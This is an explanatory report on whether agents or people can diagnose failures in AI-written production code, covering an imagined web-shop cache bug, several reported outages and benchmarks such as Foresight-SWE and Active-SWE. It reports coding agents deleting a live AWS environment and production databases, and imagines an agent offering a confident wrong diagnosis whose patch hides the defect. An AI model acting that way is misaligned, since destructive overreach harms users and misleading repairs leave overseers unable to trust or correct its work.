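# When AI-written software fails in production and neither agents nor people can find the cause

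## What happens when software fails in production, and what changes when agents wrote it

Production is the live system that real users depend on, as opposed to a test environment. An incident is an unplanned failure or degradation of a production system that needs a response. For most of the history of computing, a person had written the code that failed, and colleagues could ask that person about it. Coding agents now write much of the code that companies run. A coding agent is a language model inside a program, called the harness, that feeds it data and carries out its actions, which lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. People often approve what agents write without knowing it well, and some of it later fails in production, as code always has. It is an open question whether agents can find the fault, whether people still can, and what options remain if neither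 can.

News reports often confuse code that an agent wrote with actions that an agent took on a live system, or with advice from an AI tool that a person followed. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an action of this kind, in which Anthropic's agent Claude Code erased a developer's production database. The distinction can change what an incident is evidence of. After press reports linked several Amazon outages to AI, IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* reported a company spokesperson's statement that only one of them was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code.

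### One incident, from alert to written review

An imaginary web shop sells coffee equipment to Germany and Norway in about equal numbers. On Monday, one of its engineers asks a coding agent to make the checkout faster. The shop recalculates the delivery charge every time a shopper opens the cart, which is slow, so the agent adds a cache that stores each charge for ten minutes and reuses it for any cart with the same contents. The agent submits this as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it joins the main codebase. The tests pass. A colleague reads the 400 lines, sees nothing wrong and approves them, and the shop releases the change on Tuesday.

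The delivery charge depends on both the cart's contents and the country, but the cache ignores the country. This is a latent defect, a fault that has passed tests and review and has not yet been noticed. For three days it has almost no effect, because two shoppers in different countries rarely fill identical carts within ten minutes of each other.

At six on Friday morning the shop emails its customers an offer on a grinder and kettle bundle. Soon two people a minute are trying to buy the same two items. A Norwegian shopper sees the charge that the shop calculated for a German shopper a moment earlier. At the payment step the shop recalculates the total from scratch, finds that the two totals differ, and refuses the order.

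At 06:14 an alert goes off because more than 5% of checkouts have failed over the last few minutes. It wakes the on-call engineer, the person who must respond to incidents at any hour. The alert shows only that a number has passed a threshold, so her first job is detection, which means checking whether customers really have a problem and which customers are affected. She looks at the telemetry, the data a running system records about itself. The metrics (numbers over time) show nearly 10% of checkouts failing, against half a percent on a normal day, with the rise starting just after six. The logs (messages) contain many lines about mismatched totals. The traces (records of the path each request took) show every part of the shop responding on time.

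The next step is mitigation, which means stopping the harm whether or not anyone knows the cause. The shop released a new payment page on Thursday evening, so she undoes that release, but orders keep failing. She then sees that nearly all the failed carts contain the bundle and takes it off sale. By 06:50 the failure rate is back to normal. The mitigation has worked, although the shop is losing bundle sales and nobody knows what went wrong.

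Diagnosis, or finding the fault that produced the incident, takes the rest of the morning. Researchers call this root cause analysis. Once the team knows the cause, the repair is small: the cache must store charges by contents and country. The team closes the incident with a written review that gives a timeline, the cause, and the reasons the tests and the reviewer missed it. Google's *Practices*, part of the company's handbook on keeping large services running, gives a practical reason for the effort: its engineers want to solve only new problems by hand.

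While writing the review, the team also finds that orders paid with gift cards skip the second calculation, which no alert had caught. Since Tuesday a few of those customers have paid the wrong delivery charge, and the shop has recorded each order as a success. This is a silent failure, in which software returns a wrong result without raising an error.

### Diagnosis is a search, and the author had a head start

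*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of the same Google handbook, describes troubleshooting as an application of the hypothetico-deductive method. Engineers propose a cause that would explain what they have observed, work out what else would be true if they were right, and check whether it is.

On Friday morning the shop's team considers several possible causes. The newsletter may have brought more traffic than the servers could handle, but then carts of every kind should fail, and only bundle carts do. The payment provider may have changed something, but the shop refuses these orders before it contacts the provider. A faulty exchange rate would affect Norwegians but not Germans, who pay in the shop's own currency, and some Germans' orders have failed too. Then somebody compares the traces of good and bad orders and notices that the bad ones took their delivery charge from the cache. The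 team empties the cache and opens a bundle cart with a German address, then one with a Norwegian address. The Norwegian order fails. They empty the cache again and open the Norwegian cart first, and now the German order fails. The second test settles that the cache is at fault, since a faulty exchange rate could also have explained the first result.

Engineers with no likely cause in mind can search mechanically. If one of 40 separate changes made since the shop last worked caused the failure, they can undo half of them, see whether the failure persists, and keep halving the group that must contain the faulty change. Six rounds are enough, because six halvings can narrow up to 64 changes to one. But every round requires making the failure happen on demand. Here, the engineers would need to know to open the same cart from two countries, and if they knew that, they would already have most of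 the answer.

An agent can do this kind of search well when the failure repeats on demand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic's model Claude tried one environment setting at a time until it had isolated a single debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, which took about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. This is one success, chosen by the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how often such searches identify the wrong cause.

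A programmer who had written the code used to start this search well ahead of everyone else. Whoever wrote the cache by hand would have had to decide what to store each charge under, and might have remembered that decision within minutes of hearing "mismatched totals". Programmers also know the assumptions their code depends on, which often aren't written down in the program. Google says an engineer can investigate from first principles, but that this is slower and less effective, and says of newcomers that "there's little substitute to learning how the system is designed and built". Spiros Xanthos, who runs Resolve AI, a company that sells AI tools for this work, told IT Brew that experienced developers know things about how a system behaves in production that nobody can learn from reading the code. He has a product to sell, but his point is close to Google's.

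This description makes the past look a little better than it was. Authors change jobs and forget things, and on-call engineers have always had to repair strangers' work. Still, somebody had once thought the decision through, and that person was often nearby. In the web shop, the engineer who made the request remembers asking for a faster checkout, and the reviewer remembers 400 lines that looked fine. The agent's session has ended, and although a new session can read the code much as a newcomer would, it has the earlier reasons only if somebody saved them. Diagnosis then depends more on debuggability, which is how readily anyone can find the cause of a failure from the code and from what the running system records. It also depends more on the team's cognitive debt, the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it for their work. One employee quoted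 by Anthropic described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

### How much of the code agents write

The figures come mostly from companies reporting on themselves, and several of them sell coding agents. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its records omit some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines weren't typed by humans either.

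Anthropic has since reported a higher figure. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company says that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Part of the apparent rise of ten points in four months may be a change in what the company counts. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution". Anthropic also warns in the filing that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. Its leaders had already been citing 90% before June, but their count included scripts and experimental code. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside researcher doubted an earlier claim of the same size.

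By April 2026, AI was generating 75% of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited the April figure in late October. Snap has claimed that AI generates at least 65% of its new code, and Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that the share was 20% to 30% in some projects. Jacobs reports both figures in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

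Nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. The closest figure in EconoTimes comes from a Sonar survey of 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That category is broader than Google's, and the figure relies on people's impressions of their own work. All these shares also cover only new code. A company whose agents write three quarters of this year's code may still run mostly on code that people wrote in earlier years, so the share of running code that no person wrote is lower than the headline figures, but rising.

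### What it takes to oversee a repair

When agents write the code, it is natural to have them repair it too, with a person approving the result. That person oversees the repair only if they can tell a right explanation of the failure from a wrong one and can act on that judgment. Their approval of the pull request does not show that they can do either.

Suppose the shop had given Friday's incident to an agent, and the agent had reported that heavy traffic slowed the delivery service, so old charges stayed in the cache. It proposes keeping charges for ten seconds instead of ten minutes. The explanation is wrong, but the repair will appear to work. If shoppers open *r* bundle carts per minute and the cache keeps each charge for *T* minutes, each stored charge serves about *rT* further shoppers, so the share of shoppers who receive a charge calculated for somebody else is *rT* / (1 + *rT*).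 At two carts a minute, that share is 20/21, or 95%, when charges are kept for ten minutes, and 25% when they are kept for ten seconds. Half of those shoppers live in the other country, and bundles make up a fifth of Friday's orders, so refusals fall from nearly 10% of all checkouts to about 2.5%, and the alert stops. By Monday, with one bundle cart every five minutes, the share is down to 3%, and the failures are too few to stand out from ordinary ones. The defect remains, so refusals can rise again when the next newsletter brings more shoppers, and gift-card customers can still pay the wrong amount.

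An engineer who tests what the explanation predicts will reject the repair, even though the failure rate makes it look successful. If traffic was to blame, two carts from different countries, opened a few seconds apart at a quiet hour, should both go through. One of them fails, so she knows the explanation is wrong without having found the real cause. Checking an explanation is usually less work than finding one, which is the best reason to think people can oversee agents that are better than they are at diagnosis.

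Acting on the difference takes authority to reject the repair and time, which is getting scarcer. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates, to separate the tools' effects from other trends. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Those reviewers seem to be doing their job. But an Amazon engineer told Nolan about people so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". The study is much stronger evidence than one anonymous remark, but it measures review activity, not how well reviewers understood the changes they approved.

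When a failure has to be diagnosed within the hours an incident allows, there are four possibilities. In the least worrying one, both the agent and the people can diagnose it. The agent is probably faster, the people can catch its mistakes, and a disagreement between them is a useful warning.

Sometimes people can find the cause but agents can't. The cause may lie in something the agent has no access to, such as a delivery tariff that the warehouse agreed to by phone. People can still oversee the agent in this case, because they can reject a wrong explanation. But they lose the benefit of the agent's speed, and any time they spend disproving its suggestions.

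When only the agent can diagnose a failure, oversight weakens. How much depends on whether people can check a diagnosis they could not have found themselves. If they can reproduce a crash on demand, they can test the diagnosis by switching the suspected feature flag on and off and watching whether the crash occurs. They can't do this for a failure that happened once, under a load nobody can recreate, so approving the repair means trusting the agent.

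The remaining possibility is that neither agents nor people can find the cause, in which case nobody knows how to repair the system. The shop may still be able to limit the damage, for example by no longer selling the bundle. But it would not know which other products could trigger the same failure, or whether customers were paying wrong amounts without anyone noticing. Worse, an agent that cannot find the cause may still offer a fluent explanation and a patch. People who cannot tell whether the explanation is right will then wrongly believe that the agent has solved the problem.

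## Documented failures and what caused them

Most of what the public knows about AI-related failures comes from press reports and companies' rebuttals. In the best-known cases, an agent damaged a live system or a person followed wrong advice from an AI tool. Cases in which an agent wrote code that later failed in production would be the most useful for understanding diagnosis, but public accounts of them are the hardest to find.

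### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, went down in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, which broke the story in February 2026, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. Its sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. According to Reuters' summary of their account, engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The environment is everything the service needs to run, so deleting it takes the service down until it is rebuilt.

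Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire described as unusually pointed. Amazon attributed the event to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It nevertheless made peer review mandatory for access to production. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

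These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon concedes that an AI tool was involved and does not deny in its rebuttal that the agent deleted the environment. The newspaper's sources agree that permissions mattered. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which appears to be a copy of the original story, reports employees saying that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. It also includes Amazon's reply that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". So the agent chose a drastic repair, and the permissions allowed it to proceed. The outage required both, and the dispute is over which to call the cause.

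Amazon's point about other tools is fair as far as permissions go, but it doesn't account for how often the person or program holding those permissions would decide to delete a live environment. If agents do this more often than engineers, the same misconfiguration will cause more outages when agents hold the permissions. A single incident isn't enough to tell whether they do.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage. Amazon first told reporters that it had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then wrote that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

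Nobody on either side suggests that the cause was hard to find. The agent took the service down with one action, and Amazon examined the event in its usual written review, called a Correction of Error. The same kind of failure occurred in April 2026, when an agent deleted PocketOS's database, and in the loss of the developer's database that Nolan reported. Such incidents can be ruinous for the people who lose data, but they are evidence about what companies let agents do and provide little evidence about whether anyone can repair software that agents wrote.

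### Advice from an outdated wiki

Roytburg (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. During one outage that month, customers could not buy anything or look up prices for almost six hours, according to Heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*. In an internal email quoted by Fortune (2026), an Amazon executive admitted that the site's availability "has not been good recently".

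The Financial Times again blamed AI for outages at Amazon, and Amazon again objected. The newspaper had seen internal documents that, as quoted in Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, described a "trend of incidents" tied to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated to one another, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was still "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have. The post does not specify which outage this was or how long it lasted.

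Outdated documentation misled engineers long before AI tools existed, but someone who opens an old wiki page can often see when it was last edited and discount what it says. An AI tool may repeat the same information in a new answer without the date, so the engineer has less reason to doubt it. The tool therefore probably contributed to this incident, although Amazon is right that an engineering system should be able to contain one person's mistake.

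The internal documents and Amazon's denial may both be accurate, since "AI-assisted changes" is a much wider category than "AI-written code" and could include a setting that an engineer changed by hand on a tool's advice. They also seem to cover different periods. Amazon's post concerns outages over one week, while the Financial Times described a document that traced a pattern back to the third quarter of 2025. Staff had prepared that document for a meeting, and the newspaper, which viewed two versions, said that the reference to generative AI was removed before the meeting took place. Outsiders can't tell whether it was removed because it was wrong or because somebody found it embarrassing.

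The longest outage would matter most here. Heise reports that Amazon officially blamed a faulty software update, so this was a failure of code. If Amazon's statement is right, no AI wrote that code, but only Amazon has the records that could confirm this. The Financial Times also made mistakes, according to Amazon, and corrected some of its first claims. Quinn (2026), a longtime AWS watcher, mocks Amazon's two rebuttals, published three weeks apart, as a move from "informing" to "coping" in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. That criticism is about tone and doesn't establish who wrote the update.

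### A hidden defect with no named author

Microsoft had a much larger failure in November 2026 and published much more about it. Exchange Online, its hosted email service, became unreachable for most users at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, and the disruption lasted until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a consultant's summary of the company's final report. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) lists problems in more than 70 countries, including cancelled operations in British hospitals and disrupted courts in the Philippines and Singapore. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

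Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect in a configuration that Exchange Online used on its gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them on. Microsoft had introduced the defect in a fix it wrote for those servers. The company began releasing the fix in July, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to a post by Charles Lamanna, the executive responsible, cited in iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

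The fault was lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and contention means that tasks have to wait for it. An example with invented numbers illustrates why the better hardware fared worse. Suppose each request holds the lock for 50 millionths of a second. The lock can then serve 20,000 requests a second, however powerful the server is. A machine with 16 processor cores, each sending 1,000 requests a second, stays below that limit. A newer machine with 32 cores working at the same pace sends 32,000, and the queue grows until the machine stops responding. Microsoft's labs had concentrated their load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, so the tests missed the defect.

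The problem surfaced only on an unusual day. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved onto the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service, which would leave each remaining server with about 16% more work if the load spread evenly. Traffic then reached its North American peak. As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to healthy ones, which failed in turn, and within two hours more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Barriers meant to confine the failure to one group of servers didn't stop it from spreading.

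Diagnosis was slow. By 19:20 UTC, three hours in, Microsoft had established that the problem was the number of servers out of action, not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers did not reverse the faulty change on part of the capacity until 07:20 the next morning, 15 hours after the start. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) says that recovery took longer because Microsoft first had to identify a defect that had gone unnoticed for months. The age of the change also made it harder to find, because an engineer who looks first at the newest release, as the one at the web shop did, would have had to work back through more than three months of changes to reach it. Its age slowed the repair too, since Microsoft's normal ways of undoing a release could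 not quickly remove the July code.

According to internal memos, the engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats because the diagnostic data they needed was spread over different internal systems. One vice president compared the experience to a "fog of war". *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) relays these details from Reuters. Microsoft now wants to solve global incidents within an hour, partly by giving engineers more AI agents to help with diagnosis.

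Whether AI contributed to the defect is unclear. While engineers were still restoring service, Microsoft wrote on X that this was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Microsoft says day-long outage triggered by technical issue*. This most naturally means that neither an attacker nor an agent brought the service down, but Microsoft didn't say in that post who or what wrote the July fix. El Cronista reports that the final review also ruled out "the use of AI tools", but its summary doesn't make clear whether that includes writing the fix or only what happened on the day. People wrote the defective code if it includes writing the fix; otherwise, the author remains unknown.

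Commentators on the outage cited the share of Microsoft's code written by AI. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt*, published before the cause was known, acknowledged that Microsoft had not blamed AI-written code, but added that AI was already writing "as much as 30%" of the company's code. Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can’t keep the email going*, gave the figure as "at least 30 per cent" of new code. Both omit that the chief executive's original claim covered only some projects. Even an accurate company-wide share would be very little evidence of whether AI wrote one fix to one group of servers. Gongloff also asked whether the employees Microsoft had recently laid off or bought out could have shortened the outage, but conceded that it was impossible to say.

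The comparison is useful mainly as a warning that a long and confused diagnosis is poor evidence that an agent wrote the code. A defect that passes its tests, goes unnoticed for months and then leaves hundreds of engineers' messages pointing to different causes is what people fear from agent-written code, but it is also an old and familiar kind of software failure. Microsoft's engineers did find the cause, so even if an agent turned out to have written the fix, this would not be a failure that nobody could diagnose.

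### Why it is hard to blame AI for an outage

To show that AI-written code caused an outage, an investigator has to trace the failure to particular lines and then establish where those lines came from. Tracing the failure is ordinary diagnosis, but records of where the code came from may not exist. A pull request usually carries the name of the engineer who submitted it, even if an agent wrote every line, and engineers often edit an agent's code before submitting it. Even Anthropic's records of what Claude wrote are incomplete.

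Even if the records are perfect and an agent did write the faulty lines, using an agent may not have made the outage more likely, because a person given the same task might have made the same mistake. In the web shop, plenty of human programmers would have forgotten that delivery charges depend on the country. To learn whether agents make things worse, a company has to compare failure rates rather than counts of incidents, which can be badly misleading.

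A hypothetical company releases 5,000 changes a year, all written by people, and 1.6% of them cause incidents, or 80 in all. After adopting agents, it releases 10,000 changes a year and has 100 incidents. Agents write 7,500 of those changes, which cause 60 of the incidents, a failure rate of 0.8%. People's changes still fail at 1.6%. Staff see more incidents than before and trace most of them to AI, even though agents' changes fail half as often as people's. The company could have a "trend of incidents" tied to AI-assisted changes and also say, honestly, that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools.

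That comparison can also make agents look better than they are. If engineers give agents the easy changes and keep the dangerous ones, agents could have a lower failure rate even if they do worse on work of equal difficulty. The rate also doesn't measure how long each failure takes to diagnose. Sixty incidents that each last a day are worse than 80 that each last ten minutes. A fair test would compare changes of similar size and risk, and record how often they fail and how long people take to find the cause.

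### What a vendor's survey can add

Surveys can capture incidents that were never published. Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 engineering leaders in July and August 2026, and 81% reported an AI-linked incident in the previous six months. These answers are worth considering, but Undo benefits if readers conclude that AI-written software is hard to debug, so other explanations for them need checking too.

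A figure this high could arise even if AI-written code were no worse than other code. Suppose that 42% of new code at every company is AI-assisted, as in the Sonar survey, and that AI-assisted code accounts for the same share of incidents involving new code. The chance that at least one of *n* such incidents involves AI-assisted code is then 1 − 0.58ⁿ, or 80% for a company with three incidents in six months. That is about what Undo found. If companies had more incidents, the percentage could be the same even if AI-assisted code failed less often than other code.

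An "AI-linked" incident might be an agent deleting a database, an engineer trusting a bad answer from an AI, or a defect in code that an agent wrote. Only the last is relevant to whether anyone can maintain agent-written code. A leader who has read a year of headlines about AI outages may also be quick to link an incident to AI.

In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders also said that a hallucination, meaning a false statement that an AI tool presents as fact, had led to a wrong diagnosis. This suggests that many teams have had the problem, but it doesn't show how likely any given diagnosis is to be wrong. A leader would give the same answer whether a tool had misled the team once or every week.

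### No public case fits, and few would surface

None of the incidents described here is a documented case of AI-written code that neither agents nor people could diagnose. In the Cost Explorer and PocketOS incidents, an agent acted on a live system, and in the incident involving the outdated wiki, an engineer followed advice. Amazon denies that AI wrote the code behind its other retail outages, and Microsoft found the defect behind its incident.

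A count of zero is not very reassuring, because there are good reasons to think that most such cases would not become public. The strongest is that somebody has to know that AI-written code caused a failure in order to report it, and in the worst case nobody does. The incident would be recorded as a "technical issue", or as a fault that went away after a restart. Some cases could still be published. A team might undo an agent's change and see the failure stop without ever learning what was wrong with the change, or the cause might be found only after weeks of searching by agents and people.

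Silent failures are even less likely to be reported. The web shop's team found the wrongly charged gift-card orders only because the refused bundle orders had led them to the cache. Without the refused orders, they would have had no incident to report.

Companies also have little reason to disclose what they know. AWS wrote an internal report on the Cost Explorer outage but never published it, according to TechRadar, and the story came out because four people talked to a newspaper. Amazon said no customer had asked about the interruption. Amazon and Microsoft both sell coding agents, so they have a commercial reason to describe a failure as an access problem or a technical issue when that description is defensible. Journalists and sellers of debugging tools have reasons to attribute failures to AI, so more stories about AI outages wouldn't necessarily be better evidence.

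The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence about small and medium failures, which a company can mitigate and forget, but somewhat stronger evidence about the largest ones. When email stops for a day in more than 70 countries, customers and governments demand an explanation, and a company would struggle to hide that it still had none a week later. Microsoft had one within eight days. If outages of that size regularly ended with no known cause, at least a few would probably be public by now, whether people or AI had written the code.

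## How well agents find faults in code that agents wrote

Public incidents reveal little about whether agents can find faults in code that agents wrote, so the best evidence comes from experiments. An agent may be able to foresee and avoid a defect while writing the code, find it later before anyone has reported a problem, or repair it once somebody has described it. The common complaint that agents cannot debug their own output combines these three abilities.

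An agent could have foreseen the web shop's defect by asking, while writing the cache, whether two identical carts always have the same delivery charge. To find it later, an agent would have had to reread the checkout code on Wednesday, when no alerts were firing, and notice that the cache ignored the country. Given a message such as "some Norwegian shoppers see German delivery charges", an agent would probably have repaired the defect in minutes.

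Most of the impressive results are for repairing faults. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark (a set of tasks with automatic scoring), gives an agent a problem reported in an open-source Python project and checks whether the agent's change passes the project's tests. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can displace human review, and cites as its most direct evidence the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. But every SWE-bench task begins after a person has noticed and reported a problem, and a reviewer reading a pull request has no such report. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports can even contain the location of the fault, an error message and the expected behaviour. A high score on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that an agent could replace the colleague who approved the web shop's 400 lines.

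### Foreseeing a defect while writing the code

A contributor to Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, changed how it recognises a virtual environment, which is a folder of packages installed for one project. The new code looked for Python's standard marker file, and it passed its tests and review. But environments made with conda, a package manager, did not have that file, so Pytest began collecting test files from packages that users had installed. The problem surfaced after 23 days, and a fix followed two days later.

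In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Foresight-SWE, released in November, from 212 pairs of pull requests. In each pair, the first pull request did its job but left a defect, and the second repaired the defect. The benchmark tests whether an agent given the original task will leave the same defect.

The researchers started with 11,609 candidate pairs of a change and its later fix, drawn from 35 popular open-source projects. Maintainers had sometimes recorded which change caused the problem, but for over 90% of the collection the researchers inferred it by finding the pull request that had introduced the lines the fix altered. This method makes mistakes because the last person to touch a line isn't always the person who broke it. The researchers used language models as judges to remove doubtful pairs, then rebuilt each project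 as it stood before and after both changes. They kept a pair only if the tests for the later fix failed on the code as the original change left it, which confirms that the defect was already there.

A language model then wrote a description of the original task. The researchers discarded descriptions that gave away the defect. They also discarded those that dictated the flawed approach, because an agent that followed them could not avoid the defect. This left 492 pairs, from which they drew the 212. A co-author who had not helped to build the benchmark checked a tenth of the pairs and agreed that the original change had caused the defect in about 91% of them, while the rest were debatable.

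In the experiment, an agent receives the project and the task description, with no hint of the later defect. The foresight resolve rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every test for the stated task, breaks nothing that worked before, and also passes every test for the later defect. If only the defect tests counted, an agent that changed nothing might get credit for leaving the old, working behaviour in place.

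Across eleven models, agents completed the stated task in 60.7% of cases on average, but their average foresight resolve rate was 14.8%. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached 24.5%. Some models score badly because they can't do the stated task, so a better measure of foresight is how often a model avoided the later defect in the tasks it completed. Opus 5 completed 165 of the 212 tasks and avoided the defect in 52 of those, or 32%. The other models range from 14% to 33%. Being better at the stated task did not bring much foresight. Qwen3.8 Flash Next completed the most tasks, 92%, but avoided the defect in only 23% of them.

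One case that all eleven models failed concerns a library that builds Python classes from a list of declared fields. Users can supply a function that adjusts the fields before the library builds the class. The library used to check that the fields were in a valid order before calling this function. The task was to move the check after the call, so that it covers the adjusted fields.

The request is reasonable, but moving a few lines is not enough, because users often wrote their function as a generator, which produces values one at a time without keeping them, so a program can read it only once. The library used to read the user's fields once, but under the new order it reads them once to check them and again to build the class, and the second reading finds no fields. A test that uses an ordinary list will pass, because a list can be read twice. The fix is one line that copies the values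 into a tuple, a fixed sequence that a program can read repeatedly.

The task description doesn't mention generators. To foresee the defect, an agent has to consider what kinds of functions users supply and what happens if the library reads their output twice. The web shop's cache required the same kind of thought. The new code was fine as long as an assumption held, but neither the task nor the tests mentioned it.

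Most of the defects in Foresight-SWE were simple to repair. The researchers used a model to estimate repair times, and 125 of the 212 fixes were rated at under 15 minutes. Agents still avoided few of the defects. Their average foresight resolve rate was 18.3% for easy defects and 2.1% for hard ones. It was also lower for silent defects (12.5%) than for defects that raise an error (18.5%).

Agents missed these defects mostly because they didn't notice them, not because they lacked the skill to repair them. When Patel and colleagues gave five of the models a description of the defect and the code as it stood just before the later fix, the models repaired 91.2% of the defects on average. Their average foresight resolve rate had been 19.9%. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the foresight figure also counts failures on the original task, but even among the tasks they had completed,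 these five models had avoided only about 27% of the defects.

This is strong evidence against the blanket claim that agents can't debug, but the described defect was in code that people had written. Nobody in this experiment asked an agent to repair the defect in its own version. I expect the result would be similar for a one-line fix, but code that is laid out differently could be easier or harder to repair.

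The benchmark also cannot show that agents have less foresight than people, because it includes only defects that people missed. The original programmers and their reviewers would score zero on these 212 tasks, just as agents would score zero on a benchmark built from defects that agents left and people later fixed. The 14.8% means that agents avoided some of the defects that people had missed, but not many. That is discouraging for a company that hopes an agent will catch what its engineers miss, since agents seem to overlook most of the same defects.

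The benchmark leaves out defects that nobody ever found, and it does not penalise an agent for adding needless precautions everywhere. The models' training data may also include some of the later fixes, but the researchers note that this would raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low.

### Asking an agent to look again

If the main problem is that agents don't notice, the simplest remedy is to tell them to look. Patel and colleagues tried this with three models, in three versions. In the first, the task included an instruction to consider edge cases and details the description might have left out. In the second, the agent finished its work as usual, then ran its harness's built-in review command to inspect its patch and repair whatever it found. The third combined the two. Each cell below shows the percentage of stated tasks completed before the slash and the foresight resolve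 rate after it.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Self-review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84 / 18 | 83 / 32 | 70 / 24 | 70 / 33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 / 25 | 75 / 33 | 68 / 36 | 65 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60 / 17 | 45 / 14 | 57 / 18 | 42 / 14 |

In the researchers' detailed results, self-review raised the foresight resolve rate of all three models. For Opus 5, self-review brought a gain of 11 points and the instruction a gain of 8. These results contradict the introduction, where the researchers credit the instruction with the 11-point gain and write that review did not help.

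Self-review also made all three models worse at the stated task. After it, Opus 5 avoided the later defect in 24 more tasks than before but completed 20 fewer. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the defect in 12 more tasks but completed 31 fewer. For example, one task in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, was to stop cancelled requests from releasing a connection too early. The original programmer had blurred the difference between releasing a connection and closing it, and Opus 5 did the same when given no extra instructions. When told to consider edge cases, it kept the two separate, but it also tidied up other code and broke the behaviour it was supposed to fix.

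This trade makes more sense if the company has good tests for the behaviour it asked for. Those tests will expose a broken task before release, and the agent can try again, but they won't expose a latent defect. Self-review could therefore be worthwhile for Opus 5 despite the loss. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction alone is clearly better, because it brought a larger gain with almost no loss. Sonnet 5 got worse on both counts when given the instruction, so a team can't assume that advice which helps one model will help another.

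Even with help, the best result was 36%, compared with 92% when Opus 5 was given a description of the defect. The model could find some defects that it hadn't looked for before, but it still missed most defects when it did look.

### Finding defects that nobody has reported

A company could also have agents search its existing code for bugs. Li and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with Active-SWE. They collected 1,663 tasks from the histories of 87 open-source projects and used 400 of them for their main comparison. For each task, they gave the agent the code as it was before a known fix, without the bug report, and told it to find and fix bugs in certain files. The agent succeeded if its version passed the tests that came with the original fix.

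Claude Opus 4.8, the best of 17 models, fixed the recorded bugs in 20% of tasks. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tasks with and without the bug report. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 59% of these with the report and 26% without it. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded in 58% with the report and 17% without it.

These agents knew there was something to find, and they only had to inspect the files that the historical repair had changed. Knowing which files to inspect removed most of the search, because in the tasks with a single recorded repair, the typical project had 193,000 lines of code and the typical repair changed 12 lines in one file.

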